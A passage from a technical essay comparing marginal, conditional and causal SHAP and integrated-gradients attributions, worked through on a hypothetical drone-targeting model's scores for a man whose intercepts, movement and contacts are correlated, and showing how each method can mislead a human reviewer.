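Here $x_S$ contains the man's own values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains values for the remaining features, taken from a random member of the population. Conditional SHAP uses Lundberg and Lee's value function, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, so it takes the remaining values only from people who match the man on the features in $S$.

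Suppose he spends most nights away from home. Marginal SHAP fills in his intercepts from a random person, who probably sleeps at home. Conditional SHAP uses people who travel as much as he does. If the sources were independent, both would give the same average score, because his travel would not help predict his intercepts.

The conditional average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee's software approximated it with the marginal average. A display labelled "SHAP" may therefore show either. Tree SHAP, a fast program for tree ensembles such as SKYNET's random forest, has a marginal setting and another meant to approximate the conditional average, but the second setting does not reliably do so. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared Tree SHAP with both versions on a random forest and found that it roughly followed the marginal one.

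### Model A: one source or three

For model A, marginal SHAP gives $I$, $M$ and $C$ shares of 3, 0 and 0. If $S$ contains the intercepts, the model outputs 3. If it does not, the software fills in intercepts from the whole population, whose average is 0, and the average output is 0. Adding the intercepts to $S$ therefore always raises the average output by 3, and adding the other sources never changes it.

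Conditional SHAP requires the expected value of $I$ given the other sources. Assume that the three features follow a joint normal distribution, so that the best guess of one from the others is linear. With a correlation of 0.9, people whose movement is 1 have average intercepts of 0.9, so $v(M)=3\times0.9=2.7$. If contacts are also 1, the guess rises only slightly:

$$\mathbb{E}[I\mid M=1,C=1]=\frac{2\times0.9}{1+0.9}\approx0.947,\qquad v(M,C)\approx2.84.$$

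Contacts add little to movement because both mostly give the same information about the intercepts.

| Sources in $S$ | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Movement only, or contacts only | 0 | 2.7 |
| Movement and contacts | 0 | 2.84 |
| Intercepts, with or without others | 3 | 3 |

With three players, a source comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, half the time after each of the other two. For the intercepts this gives

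$$\phi_I=\tfrac13(3-0)+\tfrac16(3-2.7)+\tfrac16(3-2.7)+\tfrac13(3-2.84)\approx1.15,$$

and for movement

$$\phi_M=\tfrac13(2.7-0)+\tfrac16(3-3)+\tfrac16(2.84-2.7)+\tfrac13(3-3)\approx0.92.$$

Contacts get the same 0.92, and the three shares add up to 3.

Both results are correct for their own value function, but either could mislead a reviewer. Shares of 1.15, 0.92 and 0.92 make it look as though three sources corroborate the case, although the model uses only one. If the reviewer learned that the intercepts belonged to another man, she might subtract 1.15 and expect a score of about 1.85, but resetting the intercepts to the average brings the score to 0. With shares of 3, 0 and 0, she might instead conclude that nothing was left of the case, although the man's movements and contacts alone give an expected score of 2.84.

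Conditional SHAP responds to whether the other sources agree. A second man with the same intercepts but average movements and contacts also scores 3. His conditional shares are 3, 0 and 0, because his other records gave no reason to expect such intercepts. Marginal SHAP gives both men 3, 0 and 0, so the reviewer cannot tell from it that only the first man's records agree.

### Model D: the same shares for different reasons

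Model D adds the three sources, $f=I+M+C$, and the two versions agree on its shares. For any linear model, a feature's marginal share is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which here is 1 for each source. The conditional shares must also be 1 each, because the three sources are interchangeable in both the model and the data.

The increments behind these shares differ. In the marginal calculation, each source adds 1 whenever it arrives. In the conditional calculation, the first source to arrive adds 2.8 because it also reveals most of what the other two contain. The second adds about 0.15 and the third about 0.05. Equal shares can therefore result from either three separate contributions or one fact that three sources repeat.

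Developers can partly control which kind of model they get. In the leukaemia gene test described earlier, Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, whereas a Lasso picks a few. Marginal SHAP on the Elastic Net recovered the true genes about as well as conditional SHAP on the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

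A Lasso might choose a model like A, and an Elastic Net might choose one like D. If an agency preferred models like D, the shares its reviewers saw would depend less on the version of SHAP, and the system would depend less on one source. Model D still gives the man a score of 2 when the intercepts are reset to average.

### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider it at least counterintuitive to credit a source that the model never reads. They want the dummy axiom to apply to the model's own formula, so that an unused feature always gets zero. They also consider Shapley's uniqueness result meaningless as a reason for choosing SHAP, because different value functions can give widely different shares. Their alternative replaces the values of absent features with those of one fixed reference person. For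 model A, with an average person as the reference, it gives 3, 0 and 0 again.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a causal argument for the marginal version. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into the computer. An analyst can change the number for intercepts without changing what the man said on the phone or where he went. To measure that number's effect on the output, one should therefore change it and let the other numbers vary as they usually do, which is the marginal calculation.

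Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that are always both 0 or both 1, and a model that returns the first. An output of 1 is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, while marginal SHAP gives the first feature all 0.5. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's software was right and Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" the software by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

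Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, ran a simulation that closely resembles model D, with three equally correlated normal features and an outcome that depends on their sum. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, the usual marginal approximation did worse than every alternative they tried. They measured error against the true conditional values, so the simulation shows that marginal SHAP is a poor estimate of conditional SHAP when features are correlated. Janzing and colleagues would not dispute this, and it doesn't establish which of the two a user should want.

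An experiment by Frye and colleagues helps show what the conditional version measures. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and credited each drug with its average contribution to accuracy. These credits matched the original forest's conditional SHAP values, averaged over the data. So we can reasonably read a feature's conditional share as a measure of how much it helps to predict the outcome, at least when the model is good and the averages are accurate.

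Chen and colleagues called the two aims "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argued that the right choice depends on the application. They noted that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can be useful, because it may expose a proxy. If developers left tribe out of a targeting model but included home district, marginal SHAP would give tribe no credit. Conditional SHAP could give tribe a large share and alert an auditor, although simply checking which columns correlate with tribe might do the same.

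The dispute continued after their compromise. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) showed that with two features, conditional shares are the average of the shares under two causal assumptions, that the first feature influences the second and that the second influences the first. If a man's courier work explains both his calls and his travel, both assumptions are false. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed and that the marginal one has only practical problems.

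This is a strong argument against reading conditional shares as causes, but a much weaker one against reading them as evidence. Mud on a car is evidence of a drive in the country, though it didn't cause the drive. In the same way, a man's travel can be evidence about what his intercepts contain. Chen and colleagues' position seems the most reasonable, since each version correctly answers a different question.

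### Combinations that never occur

Marginal SHAP has considerable practical problems with a model built on phone records, because it can make the model score records that could not exist. Suppose one column counts all calls per week and another counts night-time calls, and the man made 40 calls, 12 of them at night. When marginal SHAP treats the total as unknown, it keeps his 12 night-time calls and takes the total from somebody else, who may have made only five calls. The model then scores a record with more night-time calls than calls overall. Similarly, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) points out that the usual calculation on US census data can combine "never married" with "husband".

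Less obvious mismatches are far more common. In the running example, 95% of people with intercepts of 1 have a movement value between about 0.05 and 1.75. Marginal SHAP draws movement from the whole population, so about 56% of the values it combines with the man's intercepts fall outside that range.

This does no harm for model A, because a straight line continues the same way everywhere. But a forest or neural network may give close to arbitrary outputs on such rows, because it was not trained on them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that is wrong only on unrealistic inputs. Its marginal shares may still be drastically wrong as an account of the truth. People can also exploit this weakness to hide what a model uses.

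The problem matters especially for systems that search for unusual behaviour. Frye and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of cases, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector identified these cases perfectly, and the correct explanation was always the five mismatched features.

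The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest shares. Marginal SHAP was wrong in a quarter of cases when there was hardly any noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The calculation had created new outliers by combining rows that did not belong together. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors, but it had an advantage no agency would have, because the researchers had generated the data and knew its exact distribution.

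### What it takes to estimate conditional SHAP

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the versions a "catch-22". Users who avoid impossible combinations have to model how all the features relate to one another, with a separate conditional distribution for each subset of known features. SKYNET's 80 features have about $10^{24}$ subsets, so software can only approximate.

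The simplest approximation is to look for people whose records match the man's. If the records contain detailed numbers, the search may find only the man himself. Whichever source is added first then identifies him and gets the whole score, so the sources get equal shares when averaged over all orders. The sources in model A would get shares of 1, 1 and 1, the same as in model D. A reviewer would see three equal contributions only because the search found no one else.

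Sundararajan and Najmi showed this on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but matching also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical shares. Accepting near matches helps, but the shares then depend on how near a match somebody decides to require.

Software can instead assume a normal distribution, as in the calculation above, or train a second model to estimate the missing averages. In a 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues consider the second approach more promising. They also warn that nobody knows the true averages outside very simple cases, so the accuracy of the estimates is hard to judge.

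Even exact conditional shares depend on which columns the display includes. If the display listed only intercepts and movement, model A's shares would be 1.65 for intercepts and 1.35 for movement. Adding contacts reduces the intercepts' share from 55% of the score to 38%, although neither the man nor the model has changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of an existing column causes the same kind of shift.

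Conditional SHAP can be seriously misleading when one source supplies many correlated features. If there were one intercept column, one contact column and eight movement columns, all almost perfectly correlated, each column would get about a tenth of the score. Movement would get about 80% in total, even if the model used only the intercept column. Marginal SHAP avoids this particular problem because it gives no credit to columns the model doesn't use.

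### Versions that use causal knowledge

If agencies know why their sources are correlated, they can use that knowledge. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, ask how the model's expected output would change if somebody intervened on a feature in the real world:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The notation $do(X_S=x_S)$ means setting the features to these values rather than observing that they have them. Setting a feature affects the features it influences but not those that influence it. The method can then divide a feature's share into a direct effect, through its own column, and an indirect effect, through the other features it changes. Marginal shares contain only direct effects.

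Model B from the running example, $f=3M$, shows how much an attribution can depend on why the inputs are correlated. Contacts are left out here, and intercepts and movement are again both 1, with a correlation of 0.9. They might be correlated because courier work affects both, or because suspicious intercepts lead the agency to track a man more closely, which raises his movement value.

| Version | Causal assumption | Intercepts | Movement |
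|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None about the real world | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional | None stated | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Causal | Courier work affects both | 0 | 3 |
| Causal | Intercepts affect movement | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Asymmetric | Intercepts come first | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The last row uses Frye, Rowat and Feige's method, which averages only over orders that place known causes before their effects. Intercepts always come first, so they get credit for all the information they provide about movement.

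The model, the man and the correlation are the same in every row. Heskes and colleagues built their comparison from causal structures that produce identical distributions, so no amount of data of this kind could show which causal assumption is right, and that knowledge has to come from elsewhere. An agency should know its own rules for cueing one sensor with another, which could be enough for the asymmetric method because it works with a partial ordering. The agency is less likely to know how a target's calls, journeys and contacts influence one another. According to Chen and colleagues, the full causal structure is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

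Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, found another problem that affects even some causal versions. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. In their simulation, 15% of patients have the disease, and both diabetes and a large breakfast raise the reading. For a reading of 150, their formula implies a probability of diabetes above 99% after an average breakfast, but only about 21% after a very large one. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative share, as if it protected against diabetes.

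They solve this by treating the other features as if somebody had set them, so a high reading no longer needs a cause. Breakfast then gets a share of zero, and its effect on how to interpret the reading counts towards the reading's share. The method requires a known causal graph and two fitted models for each feature in each context, and the researchers have not made it work for large numbers of features. It also explains how features relate to an outcome, such as having diabetes, not how a particular model computed its score.

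The result that Martin and Haufe want to remove may be the more useful one for a reviewer. A doctor who learns about the breakfast is right to worry less about the reading. Ahmad Zaidan's job similarly explained his travel. Suppose a targeting model had included a column for journalists, and that journalists were as likely as other people to be couriers. An ordinary conditional explanation could have given that column a negative share, which would have drawn attention to his job. cc-Shapley would have given the column zero and lowered the share for travel without showing the reviewer why.

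### Which version answers the reviewer

A reviewer cannot interpret a share without knowing which version produced it. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone presenting Shapley values name the version, and their 2026 survey offers a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. As they describe the two main versions, the marginal one measures how the output would change if one forced a feature to its reference value, and the conditional one measures how the expected output changes when one observes the feature.

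Marginal SHAP is the better choice for a reviewer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, provided the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of inputs. Conditional SHAP comes closer to showing which sources contain evidence about the man, provided the estimates are good and the display does not list one source many times. Causal versions suit questions about what would happen if something in the world changed, such as what the score would have been if the agency had not cued its sensors. The later experiments on professionals address whether real reviewers keep these meanings apart.

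Neither set of shares answers the question of whether the score would survive without a source. That answer lies in the value function itself, in the entry for all the sources except the one in doubt:

| If the intercepts proved worthless | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Score with intercepts reset to average, from the marginal $v(M,C)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Score to expect from movement and contacts, from the conditional $v(M,C)$ | 2.84 | 2.95 |

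SHAP calculates or estimates these numbers and then averages them with others to get the shares. For model A, the reviewer could see from the 0 that the score rests on intercepts alone, and from the 2.84 that the man's other records point the same way.

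## Integrated gradients with two nearly identical inputs

Unlike SHAP, integrated gradients on a neural network needs no background population and no estimate of how the sources correlate. But if two sources have nearly the same value, the method can give all the credit to one of them, and a tiny change in either value can move it all to the other.

### A model that takes the stronger source

Suppose developers want either source to be enough for a high score, so their model uses whichever is stronger:

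$$f(I,M)=3\max(I,M).$$

The man's intercepts are $I=1.00$ and his movement is $M=0.99$, both measured in standard deviations above average. With a baseline of 0 for both, the method divides a score of 3 between them.

Integrated gradients moves along the line $(\alpha,\,0.99\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Intercepts are the larger number at every point after the start. A small rise in the larger number raises the output three times as much, while a small rise in the smaller number changes nothing. The gradient is therefore 3 for intercepts and 0 for movement all the way:

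$$\mathrm{IG}_I=1.00\times3=3.00,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_M=0.99\times0=0.$$

Suppose one more journey raises $M$ to 1.01. Movement is now the larger number all along the line, so it gets $1.01\times3=3.03$ and intercepts get nothing. A 1% rise in the score has switched all the credit from intercepts to movement.

The Shapley value with the same baseline barely changes. In the original case, if intercepts are added first, they contribute 3 and movement contributes nothing. If movement is added first, it contributes 2.97 and intercepts contribute the remaining 0.03. Averaging over the two orders gives intercepts 1.515 and movement 1.485.

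| | Integrated gradients: $I$ | Integrated gradients: $M$ | Shapley: $I$ | Shapley: $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M=0.99$ | 3.00 | 0 | 1.515 | 1.485 |
| $M=1.01$ | 0 | 3.03 | 1.50 | 1.53 |

Movement estimates from cell towers are unlikely to be accurate to a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so measurement error could determine which source gets the credit. A reviewer who saw attributions of 3.00 and 0 might also assume the movement data were irrelevant and therefore not check them.

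### Why neither method breaks its axioms

The shares add up to the score in every row of the table. The dummy axiom rules out credit for a feature the model never uses, but it doesn't guarantee credit for one the model does use. Symmetry requires equal shares only when the two inputs have equal values, so it doesn't apply to 1.00 and 0.99. If both were exactly 1, the inputs would be equal all along the line, where the maximum has no gradient. Symmetry would then require 1.5 each, though software that breaks ties in favour of one input could still report 3 and 0.

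Sundararajan and Najmi identify two further axioms that distinguish the methods. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the inputs. If the model cubes the sum of 5 and 1 to get 216, integrated gradients gives shares of 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its share. Neither axiom helps choose between the methods here, because the maximum does not depend only on the sum of its inputs, and raising a source never lowers its share under either method in this case.

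The reversal comes from the sharp corner in the maximum. Neural networks have many such corners, because a common building block, the ReLU, outputs the larger of its input and zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that with such functions the attributions may fail to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the change in the shares can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the input. In the example, a change of 0.02 in movement shifts the intercepts' share by 3, which is 150 times as much. The closer the two values are, the larger this ratio can get.

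Rounding the corner slightly makes a large difference. Replace the maximum with

$$M+\tfrac{1}{100}\ln\bigl(1+e^{100(I-M)}\bigr).$$

The new model's scores never differ from the old one's by more than about 0.02, but integrated gradients now gives intercepts 1.86 and movement 1.13. As the corner gets sharper again, the shares return to 3 and 0. This agrees with *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), which shows that attributions for networks with maximums and ReLUs match those for smooth approximations.

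### What "no intercept" means as a number

The calculation so far used a baseline of 0, which represents the average person in these units. "No intercept" could also mean that the man made no calls, that he made calls and nobody intercepted them, or that the agency never looked. A database may store all three as zero. A later section covers this problem in a medical model.

A second possible baseline is someone who has no recorded calls and never leaves home. Suppose that this person is two standard deviations below average on intercepts and one below average on movement. A third might be a long-distance driver with average intercepts and movement of 0.5, if the reviewer wants to know how the man differs from other people who travel for work.

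| Baseline | $(I,M)$ | Integrated gradients: $I$ | Integrated gradients: $M$ | Shapley: $I$ | Shapley: $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | $(0,0)$ | 3.00 | 0 | 1.515 | 1.485 |
| No calls, no journeys | $(-2,-1)$ | 0.09 | 5.91 | 3.015 | 2.985 |
| Long-distance driver | $(0,0.5)$ | 0.06 | 1.44 | 0.765 | 0.735 |

Every row uses the same man and the same model. With the second and third baselines, movement starts larger than intercepts, which overtake it only near the end of the line, so integrated gradients gives movement nearly all the credit. The Shapley shares change in size, but each stays close to half of the total rise because either source alone accounts for nearly all of it.

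Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. In practice, these two requirements can conflict. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend an all-zero input as the natural reference for images, but also show that an object detector still draws boxes and assigns class scores when its input is completely black. An average baseline, meanwhile, may not match any real person or phone. If half the population never travels and the other half makes four trips a week, nobody makes the average of two trips, and no phone has the average SIM registration of 0.6.

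Integrated gradients gives zero credit to any feature that equals its baseline, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no credit against a black baseline even if the model recognises the bird by them. If a network scored one of SKYNET's receive-only phones highly because the phone made no outgoing calls, a baseline of zero calls would give the outgoing-call count no credit.

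### Where the path goes

The baseline fixes only where the path starts. Every path from there to the man's record divides the same total, but different paths can divide it differently. Each of the two orders in the Shapley calculation is a path. One raises intercepts to 1 and then movement to 0.99, and the other raises movement first. Integrated gradients takes the diagonal between them, raising both features together. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a player in the Shapley calculation. As the steps shrink, paths that take them in random order stay closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth model the Shapley shares approach those of integrated gradients.

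*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that every route gives the same split if the model is linear. This covers Model D from the running example, but the split for the maximum can depend on the route. The axioms don't determine a single route either. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the original argument for path methods relied on a theorem from economics that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, whereas a neural network's output can fall as its inputs rise. They could repair the argument only by adding an axiom.

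When sources correlate along a straight line, the diagonal is a fairly good route because, unlike marginal SHAP, it passes through ordinary combinations, such as intercepts and movement both at 0.5. But many sources are related in other ways. The earlier record had 40 calls a week, 12 of them at night. If we add a third column for the share of calls at night, its value is 0.3. Halfway from a baseline of zeros, the record has 20 calls, six of them at night, and a night share of 0.15. No phone could produce that record, because six out of 20 is 0.3.

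Cueing can have the same effect. Suppose the agency tracks only people whose intercepts exceed 0.7 and enters the average movement value, 0, for everyone else. The line to the man's record then passes through intercepts of 0.5 with movement of about 0.5, a combination that never occurs in the training data. The network's gradients there are largely unconstrained by training, but the method still includes them in the man's explanation.

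Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, compared the straight line with a path that moves from one real participant's genotype to the next. Their network predicted Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants in 217 people. By their measure of improbability, the straight line was 3.4 times as far from the observed data, and the gradients along it varied nearly ten times as much from step to step. The two paths' rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41, and 38 variants were in the top 100 of both.

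### Averaging baselines, or inventing a better one

Expected gradients, a common fix, averages the results over many baselines drawn from the training data. In the max example, with baselines drawn from the running example's population, intercepts get about 1.3 and movement about 1.1. Raising movement to 1.01 changes these to about 1.1 for intercepts and 1.4 for movement, so the reversal is much smaller than with a single baseline.

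However, the average hides large differences between baselines. The man's intercepts get all the credit when he is compared with about half the population, and his movement gets nearly all of it when he is compared with the other half. Someone must also choose the population, and the line from each real person to the man can still cross combinations of inputs that never occur. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives some baselines more weight than others according to a fitness score, so the problem of choosing baselines becomes one of deciding what makes a baseline fit.

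Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that averaging is not enough when disease appears as something missing. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for instance, the sign of disease can be the absence of normal contractions, so a baseline of zeros matches the region that should stand out. They want the baseline to be a realistic recording, close to the patient's own, that the classifier no longer labels as diseased. Their software generates this healthy counterfactual with either of two kinds of generative model. On three medical image datasets, this gave more faithful attributions than zeros, blurring, noise or expected gradients.

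The method would not help in the max example, because the nearest record with a score of 0 is $(0,0)$, the baseline that produced the reversal. Geiger and colleagues prove that a baseline close to the perfect counterfactual gives close to ideal attributions, but no such fixed bound can hold for a function with a sharp corner. Moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0,0.02)$ changes the shares from 3 and 0 to 1.00 and 1.94.

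An innocent version of a man's record is also much harder to define than a healthy oesophagus. Doctors have many healthy recordings to compare. Ahmad Zaidan travelled for his reporting, so a generator that removed his travel would be built on the assumption that it was suspicious.

### New paths and new weights

Niwarthana and colleagues tried to repair integrated gradients by replacing the straight line with a route through real people. They tested it on simulated data in which they had planted 30 variants as causes. With 2,000 people and interacting variants, their route scored 0.57 for recovering the planted variants and the straight line scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02. With 200 people, the scores fell to 0.19 and 0.11. When the variants' effects were additive, the two routes did about equally well, as expected from the result for linear models.

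The method does not preserve symmetry, and the segments between one person and the next still pass through inputs that were never observed. Its attributions can also reflect the agency's collection habits. In the cueing example, a path through a real person with intercepts of 0.7 and movement of 0 attributes 3.00 to intercepts when $M=0.99$ and 2.99 when $M=1.01$. The reversal is gone, but intercepts get the larger attribution because the agency collects them first.

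*FRInGe* (2026) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describe variants that use other routes. Some first move the features with the smallest gradients, some gradually sharpen a blurred picture, and others stay within what a generative model can produce. Researchers designed most of these for images, and it is unclear what blurring would mean for a call record.

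Two methods from 2026 keep the straight line but change how much each point on it counts. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages over baselines spread evenly along the line, which is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at each point by $\alpha$. This cuts the variance from random gradient noise by two-thirds. In the max example, it gives intercepts 1.5 and movement 0 before the change, and intercepts 0 and movement about 1.5 after it. The shares now add up to half the score, and the change still reverses them.

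*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) turns the squared gradients at each step into positive weights that add up to 1, and divides the rise in the score accordingly. On image classifiers, the attributions were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. But with the recommended setting, the attributions in the max example still nearly swap, from 2.86 and 0.14 to 0.14 and 2.89. The method also gives some credit to features with no effect, which is a problem when attributing a score to sources. If the model had 80 columns and only the intercept column affected the output, intercepts would get about 0.61 of the 3 points and the 79 irrelevant columns would share the other 2.39. A different setting would reduce this, but the right one depends on the scale of the gradients.

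None of these fixes makes the baseline or the path neutral. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a simple chaotic system with known equations, so they could calculate reference explanations from the physics. They found that different families of methods measured different things, and that the network's attributions could be furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best. So an accurate score is not evidence that its explanation describes the world correctly.

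### Intercepted text and contact networks

Text has no obvious zero. A network first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training, and integrated gradients works on those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to any valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zeros can reasonably represent a word with no importance. The points between zero and "meeting" are not words either. The method can still help developers. In a network that classified questions, it revealed that the name "charles" had become a cue for yes-or-no answers.

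For graphs, the same researchers explained predictions about molecules by setting the features of atoms and pairs of atoms to zero. Bonded pairs were credited with 46% of one prediction. A similar calculation could be done on a contact network, but a link with blank features may still count as a link, so blanking the details of a call may not be equivalent to removing the call from the network.

Integrated gradients normally gives identical attributions to two networks with identical outputs. Niwarthana and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails once the path runs through learned embeddings. Suppose a second network stores movement as $u=M^2$ and computes $3\max(I,\sqrt{u})$. It gives everyone with non-negative movement the same score as before. But with $I=1.00$ and $M=0.99$, movement rises quickly at first along a straight line in $u$ and stays ahead of intercepts for 98% of the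 way, so intercepts now get 0.06 and movement 2.94.

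## Retraining a model and getting a different top feature

The calculations so far used one fitted model. When sources overlap, retraining the model on the same records can change which source gets the credit, even if the scores hardly change.

Suppose intercepts, movement and contacts all measure one hidden trait, such as involvement in courier work, with equal amounts of independent noise. Models A ($3I$) and B ($3M$) from the running example are then equally accurate, and no amount of further data would show that either is better. Both give the man a score of 3, but marginal SHAP attributes all of it to his intercepts under A and to his movements under B.

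### Many models fit about equally well

More data would favour a model that uses all three sources, because combining them cancels some of the noise. When the sources correlate with each other at 0.9, the best formula with one source captures 90% of the variance in the hidden trait, and the best formula with three captures about 96%. Developers with seven known phones might not detect that difference, and even if they did, the data would not determine the weights precisely. The model $1.5I+0.5M+C$ gives scores that correlate at 0.997 with those of model D ($I+M+C$). It also gives the man a score of 3, but attributes 1.5 of it to intercepts and 0.5 to movement, instead of 1 to each.

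In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trace the work that followed in *Partial Order in Chaos*. In 2019 Fisher and colleagues defined the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error on the data stays below a chosen limit. Other researchers studied how much the predictions of these models can differ, and Laberge and colleagues studied how much explanations of single predictions can differ.

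### A ranking cannot have all three properties

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, turns the problem into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature more credit than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same whichever of the possible models the developers happened to train.
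- *Complete*: the ranking decides the order of every pair of features.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more credit to the first and some model gives more to the second. Models A and B do this for intercepts and movement. Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two sources higher, say intercepts. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model, including B. But B gives movement more credit, so a faithful ranking must put movement higher, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts movement higher instead, A produces the same contradiction.

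The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. They verified 305 theorems in total, covering much more than this argument, and the checking exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions about how software trains models. The main theorem says that one fixed ranking cannot match two models that rank features differently. It is correct, but the researchers concede in an appendix that it is close to a restatement of its assumption. The practical question is how often real models' rankings differ, and by how much.

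There is a general argument that disagreement between retrained models over the top feature is hard to avoid. If two sources are interchangeable in the data, swapping the roles of their columns in any fitted model gives another model with the same expected accuracy and the two sources' attributions reversed. A training procedure that involves some randomness and doesn't favor either column should rank each source above the other half the time.

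The result applies to any attribution method, including integrated gradients. It also applies to conditional SHAP when the two sources have equal effects, although conditional SHAP can make the disagreement much smaller. In the running example, conditional SHAP gives intercepts 1.15 and movement 0.92 under A, and the reverse under B.

### Why boosting favours the feature it picks first

Gradient boosting is a popular way to build tree ensembles. The software adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

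Suppose the first tree happens to split on intercepts. That removes the part of the signal that intercepts share with movement. Only the part of movement that intercepts do not predict, a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its variance for a correlation of $\rho$, can still attract later splits. *The Attribution Impossibility* assumes that intercepts keep competing at full strength while movement competes with this fraction. If credit is proportional to the number of splits, the feature picked first gets more credit than the other by a factor of

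$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The researchers compared this with the ratio of split counts in models trained on simulated data:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One-split trees | Trees three levels deep | Trees ten levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the prediction for one-split trees is almost five times too high. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from the assumptions about boosting, but it could not check whether boosting software satisfies them. The researchers correct the formula to account for a single split capturing at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. With a fitted value of 60%, the formula becomes $1/(1-0.6\rho^2)$ and predicts about 2.2, close to the measurement.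 The corrected formula does not work for trees ten levels deep, where the ratio is above 2 even at low correlations. The researchers describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude predictions.

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the formula. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied only the number of trees. In a single boosted model, the leading feature's share of the group's credit kept growing as they added trees. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method they tested. An agency that responded to unstable explanations by training a bigger boosted model could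 therefore make them less stable.

In a random forest, the type of model SKYNET used, the trees do not correct one another, so each of two interchangeable features should get about half the splits, and the ratio between them should approach 1 as the forest grows. The researchers argue this but did not test it. If they are right, the order of the two features could still change with every retraining, but the difference in credit would be too small to matter. Counting reversals does not distinguish this harmless case from one like A and B, where all the credit moves from one feature to the other.

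### How often the order changes

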